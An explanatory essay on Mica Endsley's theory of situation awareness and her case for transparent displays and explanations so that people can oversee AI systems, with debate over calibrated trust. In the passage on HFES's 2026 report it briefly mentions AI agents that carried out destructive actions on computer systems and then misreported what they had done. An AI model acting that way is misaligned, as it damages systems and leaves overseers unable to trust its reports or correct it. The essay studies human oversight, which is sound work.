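# Mica Endsley on transparency, explainability and situation awareness in human-AI teams

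## Situation awareness and why AI makes it harder to keep

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term is used in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, gave it its standard definition in 1988 and set out a full theory of it in 1995. She was the first human factors engineer to serve as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, and she chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which reviews research on teams in which people and AI systems have interdependent roles and a shared goal.

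Endsley makes her case about AI in two 2023 articles. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes five "ironies", the first about the limits of AI and the other four about the problems that its growing ability and fluency cause for people. *Supporting human-AI teams* covers the remedy, which is to use displays and explanations to keep the operator (whoever uses or oversees the AI system while it works) informed. The text of the second article was not available for this account, which reconstructs its argument from *Ironies*, the National Academies report and a recorded talk on the same subject distributed by DVIDS, the US military's media service.

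Endsley argues that people can oversee an AI system only if they can perceive what it is doing, understand it and predict what it will do next. Much law and policy assumes that people can oversee AI. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point to the EU AI Act, which makes effective human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems.

### Three levels of awareness, and the mental model behind them

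Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the things that matter in a situation, level 2 is understanding what they mean together, and level 3 is projecting what will happen in the near future.

For example, a driver may be on a motorway in a car that is steering itself and holding its speed. At level 1, she sees traffic cones ahead, a lorry alongside and the dashboard icon for active lane-keeping. At level 2, she combines these to understand that her lane is closing and that the car is following painted lines that lead into the cones. At level 3, she projects that the car will hit the cones in about six seconds unless she brakes, since the lorry fills the next lane. She could fail at any of these levels. If she saw the cones and the icon but assumed the car would move over by itself, she would have only level 1 awareness.

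She got from level 1 to level 2 because she knew before the trip that this system tracks paint and ignores cones. That knowledge is part of her mental model, a lasting picture of how a system works, which a person uses to interpret the system and predict its behaviour. SA goes out of date in seconds, but a mental model may serve for years. The National Academies describe SA as something people keep updating within these more static models. In *Ironies*, Endsley says the mental model directs attention to the information that matters (the driver looks at the paint) and lets a person combine that information into comprehension and projection. A wrong model can therefore spoil SA even when the person has looked at everything.

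Researchers disagree about how well SA predicts performance. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies, in which 89% of the studies with objective measures found that SA predicted performance, with a mean correlation of 0.46. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, prefer another meta-analysis that put the correlation at 0.26. They add that self-report measures of almost any kind correlate with performance at 0.2 to 0.5, so a positive correlation is weak evidence that SA is a distinct construct. Endsley and Sasangohar criticize that meta-analysis for ignoring which aspects of SA should affect which aspects of performance. Squared, the two correlations correspond to about 21% and 7% of the variation in performance, so SA is one influence among several on either estimate. The narrower claim that matters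 for oversight depends less on this dispute. Someone who does not know what a system is doing is badly placed to correct it, whether or not that knowledge is called SA.

### Out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when she has lost track of an automated process and cannot readily take over. According to the National Academies, people working with automation are slower to notice that something has gone wrong, and then slower to understand what it is.

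Endsley traces the condition to several causes. The simplest is a poor display, since an operator can't perceive the system's mode or inputs if the screen hides them. Vigilance also declines during a long watch in which nothing happens. Complacency is closer to a choice, and often a sensible one at the time, because an operator who has seen the system work many times looks elsewhere. The last cause is lost engagement, because a person who only watches a task takes in less of it than a person who performs it, even while paying attention. A better display can fix the first problem but can only help with the rest. Endsley acknowledges in *Ironies* that people who rely on the AI and direct their attention elsewhere may miss a problem however transparent the system is.

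Much of her evidence comes from aviation. She cites a count of 26 accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to work with it correctly. She finds similar failures behind major accidents in power grids and oil drilling. Such accident lists show that the problem is real and sometimes fatal, but they are little help in estimating how common it is, because they leave out the flights on which a pilot stepped in successfully or the automation prevented a crash.

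In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) concluded from this research that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. She calls this the automation conundrum. More automation can mean automating more functions, running them for longer, giving the machine more authority or letting it carry out longer sequences of steps. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described part of this problem in 1983, observing that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job and takes away the practice that would prepare them.

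The conundrum is a claim about the overseer, so it can hold even when the total number of accidents falls. Suppose a system fails 100 times in a year and its operator catches 80 of the failures, so 20 get through. Its successor fails 10 times, and the operator, who now has little reason to look, catches 2, so 8 get through. The operator has become much worse at her job, but the public is safer. The danger is that an engineer who assumes she still catches 80% of failures will expect only 2 to get through, a quarter of the actual number. It also matters which failures remain. Human factors researchers use the term "lumberjack effect" (the taller the tree, the harder it falls) to describe how more automation improves results in normal operation but can make them worse when something fails.

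One way to avoid this problem is to build systems that don't need a human overseer. Endsley and Sasangohar say the robotaxi company Waymo did this, skipping partial automation because of its human-factors problems and working on full automation instead.

### What machine learning adds

All of this applies to automation that engineers program by hand. Endsley holds that the whole problem carries over to AI, since producing the automated behaviour in a new way does not change the operator's position. She then gives two reasons, both concerning the mental model, why the problem is worse with machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data.

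The first is that people cannot inspect the system's logic. Conventional automation can be complex, but somebody wrote its rules and could in principle put them in a manual. A learned system has no distinct rules, and Endsley notes that even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it is using. If the lane-keeping system in the example were a neural network, people might not know whether it responds to cones until it met some in an unusual arrangement. Users have to build their mental models from experience, and those models are often wrong. The opacity is a matter of degree, and Endsley herself worked in the 1990s on extracting understandable rules from learned systems. By her account, though, such methods have mostly helped developers more than users.

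Her second reason is that the system's behaviour can change after the user has learned it. She has in mind systems that keep learning as they encounter new situations, so that a user's accurate mental model becomes inaccurate without any sign to the user. Today's language models mostly change when the developer replaces one version with the next, but this also leaves the user with an outdated mental model. The National Academies also define "model drift", in which the relationship between a system's inputs and the right outputs shifts over time, so that its predictions grow less accurate even if nobody has changed the system.

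These two difficulties are worse together because opacity forces people to learn from experience, and change makes that experience outdated. AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little human involvement, may make it outdated sooner. Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) extend the theory of team SA to such agents and argue that human teammates can no longer assume, among other things, that a system's governing logic is stable. In their view, people and agents have to keep their understanding aligned as plans unfold and priorities shift, not just agree on a single output.

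### Does the argument need AI to be weak?

The first of Endsley's ironies is that AI "is still not that intelligent", and this part of her 2023 article has aged badly. She wrote that ChatGPT could only rephrase the information in its underlying database and predict likely next words, and suggested that generative AI was an excellent mimic without a real ability to solve novel problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...". The model could not have taken the disproof from a database, because none contained it. In October 2026 Chandra and colleagues reported in "TheoPhysEval" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical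 physics and had found errors in the human solutions.

Her claims about reliability outside the laboratory have held up better. In March 2026 her professional society, HFES, repeated in *The AI Danger In the Making* that AI is "still not sufficiently intelligent" to perform reliably in complex settings where lives are at stake. The society bases its judgment about intelligence partly on Endsley's own 2023 article, which adds no new evidence. It also cites more useful evidence from recent work on agents that carried out destructive actions on computer systems and misreported what they had done. False status reports like these damage SA at level 1, and greater intelligence does not make a system less able to produce them.

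Endsley concludes from the first irony that AI "will not take over functions and tasks completely", so designers must build it to work with people. That conclusion depends on AI being limited. If a system becomes good enough to run without supervision, as Waymo's strategy supposes, the operator's SA is no longer the safeguard. The rest of her argument depends on much less. A very capable system can still be opaque and still change between versions, and the conundrum grows with ability because a more reliable system gives its overseer fewer reasons to look. These parts of the argument require only that the system sometimes fails in ways that matter, and that a well-informed person could still notice and correct the failure. The second condition may prove the harder one to meet as AI systems come to outperform the people checking them.

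De Winter and Eisma wrote in June 2025 that the traditional story about loss of SA was becoming "less interesting and relevant", because people increasingly use AI as an aid that enriches their own thinking. That has since become harder to believe, at least in programming, where people now hand the work to agents and check the result.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people six Python tasks each to complete with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch, and the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects, and were highly confident in 34 of the 43 cases where they did not. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but experience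 with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. This would be consistent with complacency developing after just one correct task, but the second figure comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment a visible failure did not improve later detection. The study also did not vary the agent's reliability, so it cannot confirm the conundrum directly.

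Interviews suggest that the same shortcut is common at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, and found that some treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. Xu, Xue and Tarafdar (2026), in *Cognitive Offloading in Human-GenAI Collaboration*, interviewed 45 professionals and concluded that handing mental work to generative AI can lead people to accept its output uncritically and do less to compensate for its faults. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI weakens the skills needed to check it. Theirs is a position paper, and it shares an author with the developer study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

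A more basic reason for caution in applying the older research is that researchers established the classic effects of automation, including the lumberjack effect, only in trained operators working within bounded domains. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) make this point in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. Generative AI has nearly a billion users, most of them untrained, who ask it about anything. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the old effects persist in these conditions, grow stronger or turn into something else. Unlike Endsley's pilots, who knew what a normal flight looked like, someone who asks an AI system for a legal contract may never have seen a good one.

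## What transparency and explanation each do for the operator

Endsley wants AI systems to inform their operators through transparency and explainability. She uses "transparency" to mean a display that makes an AI system understandable and predictable while it is operating. Explainability is a system's ability to give the reasons behind its outputs or actions, usually afterwards. In the conference slides *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) adds that transparency is part of the operator's normal interface and covers much more than reasons. Explanations concentrate on why the system did something and are given separately from its actions. The National Academies committee uses "transparency" for both, and calls the live part "display transparency".

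### Why the two have different jobs

Endsley begins her argument with the time pressure on operators. Drivers, pilots and power-grid controllers make many decisions while the situation is still changing, and they must make some of them within a few seconds.

Such decisions require both understanding and projection. A driver deciding whether to take the wheel needs to know what the car is doing now. She also needs to know what it is about to do, because her choice can affect only what happens next.

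Explanations rarely give her that in time. Most concern something the system has already done or decided, and they take effort to absorb. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley warns that people can easily become overloaded if they have to look into the factors behind every action or recommendation. The driver in the earlier example had about six seconds before her car hit the traffic cones, but she would need ten seconds to read a 40-word explanation at an ordinary speed of about four words a second.

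Endsley concludes that the display must already show the information an operator needs for an immediate decision, including what the system is doing and what it will do next. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, an October 2024 webinar hosted by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, she described this kind of transparency as "current and prospective" and explainable AI as "primarily retrospective".

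Endsley argues that explanations are good at building the operator's mental model. An explanation of a past mistake gives a driver a better picture of how the system works, which makes the display easier to interpret later. Explanation therefore contributes to projection only indirectly and with a delay, and projection depends mostly on the display. Endsley's National Academies committee took the same view of fast-moving military operations.

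Machine learning gives her another reason to rely on the display. Her 2019 slides mention systems that may change daily, weekly or monthly, so their users "can't just train once and be done." A live display can show what the system can do after the latest change, even if the operator's mental model predates it. This works only if the display draws on the system's actual state. If a designer hard-coded the system's limits into the interface, an update could make the display as outdated as the operator's mental model.

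### What the display should show

In *Ironies*, Endsley divides what the operator needs to know into three kinds of awareness. Task awareness (she calls it "taskwork SA") concerns whatever the job requires the operator to know about the world and the equipment. Agent awareness concerns the AI itself, which the operator must understand in order to oversee it. Teamwork awareness concerns how the person and the AI divide and coordinate their work.

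On the motorway, the driver has task awareness if she knows that her lane is closing and that a lorry fills the next one. She has agent awareness if she knows that the car is following the painted lines and will not react to the cones. She has teamwork awareness if she knows whether she or the car is steering now, and who will be steering in ten seconds. She could understand the road ahead and still crash because she was wrong about who was steering.

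Endsley's list of what the AI should show falls roughly under these headings:

| Kind of awareness | What the AI should show |
|---|---|
| Task | What it has detected; how it interprets this; what events it projects; where its information comes from and how reliable that is; how confident it is in its assessments |
| Agent | Its current state or mode; how well it is performing; whether it can handle the present situation and the ones coming up; what it plans to do |
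| Teamwork | Its goals; the functions it currently has; how its status affects the operator's tasks, and the reverse |

Some of these items used to need no display. When engineers fixed the division of labour in advance, an operator could learn it once and keep it in her mental model. The National Academies committee points out that if people and AI systems trade tasks during the work, the operator has to track the current division as part of her SA.

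A single percentage also can't fully describe confidence. The committee describes a model by Endsley and Debra Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen and about whether a given action will work. In a car, for example, low sun may be shining into the camera, the software may be unsure whether an orange shape is a cone, and it may be unclear whether a lorry will slow down or whether braking would be better than changing lanes. A driver would respond differently to each.

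The hardest item on the list is whether the system can handle what is coming up, because the system must be able to estimate its own limits before a display can show them. Endsley lists this ability among those developers still have to build. Without it, a display may show high confidence until the system fails.

Showing what the system has detected partly solves this problem. If the driver sees cones through the windscreen but none on the screen, she can work out that the car has missed them, even though the car has no measure of what it fails to detect. The National Academies committee notes that both Endsley and the psychologist Christopher Wickens recommend showing the data a system takes into account, partly for this reason. But this only works if the operator has her own view of the situation. Someone who reads an AI system's summary of 500 documents has no such view unless she opens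 the documents.

Endsley calls her method for designing such displays SA Oriented Design. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) sets out its principles for automation. Designers should present the required information clearly and make the automation's state, mode and limits stand out. They should support people through mode changes, including unexpected returns to manual control. Operators should also be able to tell from the interface what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Endsley applied these principles to a Tesla, and used Tesla's automated driving as her example again in the 2024 webinar.

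*Ironies* draws on her earlier road study of a Tesla Model S to say that an autopilot makes a driver's SA more variable. SA sometimes improves because the driver is freer to look around, but it can also worsen because of complacency, poor engagement and limited information about the autopilot.

### Before and after the road works

Suppose the driver's car has the kind of display Endsley recommends. Twenty seconds before the lane closure, it shows that lane-keeping is active, highlights the painted lines the car is following and draws the car's planned path along them. If the software can recognise road works, the display also shows that the software can't handle them and that the driver will have to steer. If the software can't recognise them, she can still see that the planned path runs straight through the cones. Either way, she has time to check on the lorry, slow down and take over.

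She has learned little from the display about why the car behaves like this. She does not know whether it would have followed the paint past solid barriers, at night, or on a road with temporary yellow lines painted over the white ones.

That evening she reads an explanation in the car's app. It shows that the software relied on the painted lines because the camera had a clear view of them, and that it gave almost no weight to objects at the edge of the lane. This corrects her mental model, so the next time she sees fresh paint and cones together, she can expect trouble before the display shows anything.

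But the explanation came too late for the first closure, and she cannot learn from it whether there will be cones around the bend tomorrow, whether she will have lane-keeping on when she gets there, or whether an overnight update will have changed the software. Because the explanation covers a single event, she might also conclude that the car ignores all cones, when it ignores only those that leave most of the lane clear.

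This is the division of labour that Endsley describes. The example suits it well because a driver at motorway speed has very little time and can see the road for herself.

### How much time the operator has

Many people who work with AI have much longer to decide. A doctor may have an hour to consider a recommended treatment, and a programmer may have all afternoon to review an agent's code. The National Academies committee says that both explanations and displays may directly affect people's decisions when they have time to review and process the explanations.

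The committee also clarifies the word "retrospective". An explanation normally concerns a decision the AI has already made, but the person may not have decided yet. If an AI system recommends a drug and explains why, the doctor still has to choose whether to prescribe it. The explanation can change that choice directly, without first improving a mental model that she uses for later decisions. Endsley's claim that explanation helps only indirectly therefore applies to work under time pressure, not to oversight in general.

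Christopher Miller, another human factors researcher, makes nearly the opposite objection. According to the National Academies committee, he thinks military operators in demanding conditions cannot absorb live transparency either, because they have too little attention left to review what an AI system is doing. He therefore thinks they should get this information in training, planning and briefings before the operation, or in debriefings after it.

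Miller's objection applies Endsley's first premise to her own remedy. If operators lack the time for explanations, they may also lack the time for a crowded display. Organisations often introduce automation because their operators already have too much to do, and every item on a screen takes attention from something else.

Planning can also give an operator more awareness than one might expect. Suppose she has agreed that a drone will fly out for half an hour, photograph a pipeline for an hour and return. Twenty minutes after take-off, she knows roughly where it is, why it is there and what it will do next, without looking at a display. But if a strong headwind has delayed the drone, she will be wrong, and she could not have learned of the delay from a briefing before the flight.

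Endsley comes closest to replying in *Ironies*, where she says that real-time transparency can show people changes in the AI that they have not kept up with and how well it is performing in the current context. This is a good reason not to rely on planning alone, but it does not show that a busy operator can take the information in. Her 2019 slides list "persistence", the continuing presentation of information, as a goal for transparent interfaces, and Miller's objection applies most strongly to this feature. The studies that the committee cites have conflicting results on whether transparency adds to workload.

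The committee left the choice between the two views open and asked for research into which information people need before, during and after different kinds of operation, and whether displays should present it continuously, in sequence or on demand. One sensible way to divide the information would be by how quickly it changes. A briefing can cover the system's goals, its known weaknesses and the planned division of tasks, leaving the display free to show where events have departed from the plan.

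In some work, neither approach lets a person catch individual errors. The committee's example is AI operations that run too fast or involve too much data for people to follow. Nobody expects the operator to step in before an error occurs, but she may still be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves afterward. She needs to know whether the system as a whole is working properly, and a display of each action would not help her much.

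### Reasons and predictions in both places

Endsley's contrast also rests on the assumption that reasons take a long time to absorb. Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, give grounds to doubt this. Their SAT model adapts Endsley's three levels to specify what an AI agent should convey, all of which can appear in the live display. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it has considered. Level 3 covers its projections, the likely consequences of its actions and its uncertainty about them.

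They applied the model to a simulated robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Icons on its display show what the robot plans to do, the main factor behind that choice (such as saving time or resources) and the expected result. The reason is a single icon that a soldier can read at a glance, and participants who saw the additional information reported no greater workload.

A reason shown in the live display can also directly improve the decision at hand. Suppose a planning agent sends a convoy on a long detour and shows that it is avoiding a bridge it has listed as closed. The operator has just heard that the bridge has reopened, so she tells the agent to ignore that constraint. If the display had shown only the planned route, she might have accepted the detour. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of correction in general terms.

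Endsley would probably accept the example, because her 2019 slides also put reasons on the display. They list why the system is doing what it is doing, including its current goal and the logic behind its behaviour, among the things an operator has to understand in real time. This makes the line between transparency and explanation less clear than her webinar abstract suggests. If any short, timely reason counts as transparency, then explanations are slow and retrospective by definition. Experiments could test only the narrower claim that an account detailed enough to correct someone's mental model is too long for a busy operator to use.

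Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, avoids this difficulty by defining transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it, whenever either happens. Under these definitions, a dashboard that shows the car slowing down is transparent, and one that adds "cones ahead" is also explainable. Endsley would class both as transparency. Anyone comparing studies of "transparency" with studies of "explanations" therefore has to check what the participants saw and when they saw it.

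Sanneman and Shah (2022) pose a more direct challenge to Endsley's decision to assign projection mainly to the display. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, they design explanations for all three levels of SA. Explanations for perception cover what the system did or is doing, and those for comprehension cover why. Explanations for projection cover what the system will do next, what it would do in a similar situation, or what would have to change to produce a different outcome.

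Part of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. Sanneman and Shah use the word for any information a person needs to infer how a system works or will behave, so much of what Endsley puts on a display would qualify. They agree with her that workload should determine when people receive explanations and how much each one contains. To decide what a particular person needs, they recommend Endsley's goal-directed task analysis, in which a designer identifies the person's goals, the decisions each goal involves and the information each decision requires at every level of SA.

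Sanneman and Shah's main example, a rover looking for water on another planet, supports Endsley's view that operators need direct help with projection and can't be left to derive it from reasons. An engineer who monitors the rover needs to know how much charge the battery has (level 1), how much power the trip to the next site takes (level 2) and whether the rover can make the trip and still do its scientific work there (level 3). A very skilled engineer might work out the third answer from the other two, but Sanneman and Shah say that people often cannot do such calculations by hand or in the time available, so the system should supply the answer. They add that an explanation of one decision does not necessarily let a person predict others.

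Sanneman and Shah's framework goes beyond Endsley's division by including "what if" explanations. A live display shows what the car plans to do on the road as it is. It does not normally show what the car would do if the cones blocked the whole lane, or how much of the lane they would have to block before it stopped. An explanation can cover such cases, and it then describes what the car might do rather than what it has done. A driver would still have to study it before the journey, which makes it closer to Miller's briefings than to Endsley's display. In *Ironies*, Endsley cites with approval Sanneman and Shah's advice on fitting explanations to users, but she does not discuss whether "what if" explanations should have a larger part in projection.

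### Whether explanations build good mental models

Even the more modest role that Endsley gives explanations may be hard to fulfill. Current methods include fitting a simpler model that imitates the complex one, changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and producing heatmaps of the features the system used. Endsley finds such methods more useful to developers than to users. For example, a heatmap may show that a car's software relied on the painted lines in a single image, but the driver still has to work out from many such images what the software will do on a new road.

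As of late 2026, researchers who study the inner workings of AI models still cannot fully explain how a large model arrives at its outputs.

Endsley cites Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people's inaccurate mental models of AI systems are very hard to correct. If so, an explanation after an error may also come too late because the driver has already settled on her own theory of how the car works. That is a reason to explain a system's limits during training, before users form such theories.

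## How understanding an AI system leads to calibrated trust

An operator who understands what an AI system is doing still has to decide whether to rely on it. Endsley wants displays and explanations to give the operator calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the current situation.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as a person's attitude that a system will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Endsley's National Academies committee uses their definition. Reliance is an action, such as leaving the autopilot on. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and time. An operator may rely on a system she distrusts because she is too busy to do the job herself. She may also leave a system she trusts switched off because engaging it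 takes more effort than it saves.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads people to misuse automation. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers.

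Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say this needs more research. They describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53% of the automation's failures, while those who scored low detected 19%.

### Why average reliability is not enough

Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in rain. Clear weather accounts for 80% of cases. The operator working alone is right 80% of the time in both conditions.

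| What the operator does | Clear (80% of cases) | Rain (20% of cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always relies on the AI | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Never relies on the AI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Relies on it only in clear weather | 95% | 80% | 92% |

An operator who knows only that the AI's average accuracy is 88% and her own is 80% will rely on the AI every time. Her trust matches the AI's average, but she accepts 120 errors in 1,000 cases. If she relied on the AI only in clear weather and on her own judgment otherwise, there would be 80 errors. Neither she nor the AI has become more accurate, so the reduction comes entirely from knowing which situation she is in.

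Lee and See say trust has high "temporal specificity" if it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do, and low specificity if it follows only long-term ones. They use "resolution" for how sharply trust separates different levels of capability. An operator whose trust falls from 90% in clear weather to 85% in rain has noticed that the AI is less capable in rain, but the resolution of her trust is so poor that she still thinks the AI is better than she is and relies on it.

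She also has to avoid mistaking clear cases for rainy ones. Her overall result, as a percentage, is 88 + 4*r* − 12*f*, where *r* is the share of rainy cases she recognises and *f* is the share of clear cases she mistakes for rainy ones. If she recognises all the rainy cases but mistakes a third of the clear ones for rainy, her result is back at 88%. A display that warns her too readily could therefore be no better than having no display.

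To reach 92%, she needs to know that the AI is weaker in rain (her mental model) and that it is raining or soon will be (her situation awareness). In Endsley's scheme, explanations mainly improve the mental model, while the live display mainly improves situation awareness.

But the operator may not need to understand much. Lee and See say trust can rest on a system's performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). A record of the AI's results, sorted by weather, is information about performance, and it would be enough to get her to 92% even if she had no idea why rain causes trouble. Understanding the process helps in conditions the record doesn't cover. If she knows that the problem is water on the lens, she can expect the same trouble from sea spray on a sunny day, which nobody has tested.

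Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance where complete understanding is impractical, so trust partly replaces understanding. Endsley wants trust to follow from understanding. Lee and See's view seems more realistic for opaque learned systems, but it leaves the operator at risk of misplacing trust in any situation that the system's track record does not cover.

The example also depends on the operator and the AI being weak in different conditions. If rain cut her own accuracy to 50%, she should rely on the AI in all weather, and noticing the rain would not change her decision. The National Academies committee quotes Chiou and Lee (2021) as saying that calibration does not matter when the person's performance and the machine's are highly correlated. Calibration would also stop mattering here if the AI became more accurate than her even in rain. Chiou and Lee add that it can be right to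 rely on an AI that is worse than a person if this frees the person for something more important.

When people and AI have different strengths, the benefit of combining them seems to depend on calibration. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, cite meta-analyses suggesting that human-AI teams can outperform both people and algorithms working alone. This happens only when the collaboration is well calibrated and people understand when and how to rely on the AI; otherwise, the team can do worse than either alone.

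### What gets in the operator's way

Endsley's third irony is that the more capable an AI system is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings. People who believe their situation awareness is poor usually act cautiously and look for more information. An operator who has missed the rain has no reason to do so, because she doesn't know she has missed anything.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley cites her own meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between objective measures of people's situation awareness and their own ratings of it. She gives several reasons, including that people don't know what information they are missing and that they learn little from outcomes, since a driver, for example, can be inattentive for years without crashing.

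She also cites a 2023 study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46% of drivers believed that Autopilot improved their SA, while 45% reported more complacency, 21% over-reliance, and 15% mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Endsley considers these answers directly at odds. The percentages alone do not establish that, because the 46% and the 45% could be entirely different drivers. Even a driver who gave both answers could have been right, since Endsley thinks Autopilot improves SA at some times and worsens it at others. The meta-analysis is better evidence for her claim because it compares people's beliefs with measurements.

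The fourth irony concerns the AI's hidden limits. Endsley uses "bias" broadly, to include any use of an AI system outside the conditions it was trained for. If the training data included few examples of rain, the developers may not know that rain is a problem, and the users are even less likely to know.

Organisations often expect operators to make up for such gaps with their own judgment. Endsley replies that the AI's recommendation influences that judgment. People tend to anchor on the recommendation, then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which creates confirmation bias. In the weather example, suppose the operator notices the rain every time and decides for herself, but sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed. Her accuracy in rain falls from 80% to 70%, and overall accuracy falls from 92% to 90%, so she loses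 half the benefit of noticing the rain.

Anchoring may be partly avoidable. Gonzalez and colleagues report that teams perform best when people question an AI's recommendations. They say that clinicians working with AI did better than either alone when the clinicians were trained to question the system and the system supplied evidence for its outputs.

Endsley's fifth irony is that the more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is for people to tell how trustworthy it is. People normally judge information by its source, its age, and whether it is noisy or conflicts with other data. Fluent language removes these cues. The sentence "the mountain pass is open to lorries" reads the same whether it comes from an inspection this morning or a three-year-old web page, and whether or not another source contradicts it.

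Computers took away useful cues long before chatbots existed. Lee and See quote a boiler operator interviewed for a 1988 book by Shoshana Zuboff. He used to judge the boiler by its sounds and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable after computerization separated him from them.

Endsley's main figure for chatbots comes from a now-dated test in early 2023, in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 known misinformation topics. She expected the filtering of misinformation to improve, and her point about missing cues does not depend on the error rate. If anything, a rare error in fluent prose is harder to spot than a common one. Designers can restore many of the cues. Gonzalez and colleagues say AI systems can provide confidence scores and links to evidence, but warn that language models may still present outdated information with confidence.

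### How an explanation can raise trust without calibrating it

Lee and See describe three routes by which information affects trust. The affective route works through feeling, so people trust what makes them comfortable and lose trust when something violates their expectations. The analogical route works through familiar patterns, such as a person's profession, a set of rules or a reputation. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. The analytic route is reasoning about how the system works and what it is likely to do. It takes the most effort, and Lee and See think feeling influences analysis more than the reverse.

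The National Academies committee applies this model to explanations. A friendly, confident explanation can raise trust by appealing to users' emotions. One written in a pilot's vocabulary can gain some of the trust people give to pilots, regardless of its content. Only the analytic route depends on whether the explanation reveals the system's actual reasoning, which the committee warns may be beyond a typical user's comprehension. The committee cites studies in which explanations increased trust without giving people meaningful new information, and notes that this may lead to over-reliance.

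This could easily harm the operator in the weather example. Suppose she estimates the AI's accuracy at 90% in clear weather and 75% in rain. Both estimates are wrong, but they lead her to the right choices because she does better than 75% on her own. The developer then adds a well-written explanation to every recommendation, and her trust rises by ten points in all weather. She now puts the AI at 85% in rain and relies on it there too. Her accuracy drops from 92% to 88%, even though users would report in a survey that they trust the system more since the update.

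An explanation that mentioned water on the lens could instead lower her trust in the system when it rains and leave it unchanged in clear weather. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation works. A better measure is how much more people trust the system when it is right than when it is wrong.

### Showing the operator how confident the system is

A more direct approach is to display the system's confidence or uncertainty. The National Academies committee found mixed results. In a study by Stowers and colleagues (2017), adding information about uncertainty improved performance. Kunze and colleagues (2019) found that it improved trust and helped people take over from the system, but increased their workload. Other studies found no matching improvement in trust. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a good uncertainty display should lower trust whenever the system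 is performing poorly.

In an experiment, Endsley and Kiris (1994) found that the way an AI system's confidence was shown significantly changed how long people took to decide. Selcon (1990) found that people took longer when the displayed confidence was high, which most designers would not expect.

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) ran an experiment very close to the weather example. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and, at each checkpoint, either let it look for potholes automatically or inspected the image themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather, which took the form of a storm with thunder and poor visibility. An on-screen indicator always showed the automatic inspection's current reliability.

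People who had only the indicator inspected 15% of the images by hand in good weather and 22% in bad, a difference that was not statistically significant. Another group also saw the message "This choice might not be a good idea" when they kept choosing automatic inspection in the storm. Their share of manual inspections rose from 17% to 63%. They were also better at telling potholes from intact road than the group without a message. Their overall accuracy in bad weather was 72%, compared with 60% for the group without a message, though accuracy did not differ significantly across the experiment's five groups.

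Okamura and Yamada suggest that people who had only the indicator may have perceived the change without understanding what it meant for their task. In Endsley's terms, they would have had level 1 SA but not level 2. If so, a display should show the right number and also make clear what it means for the choice at hand.

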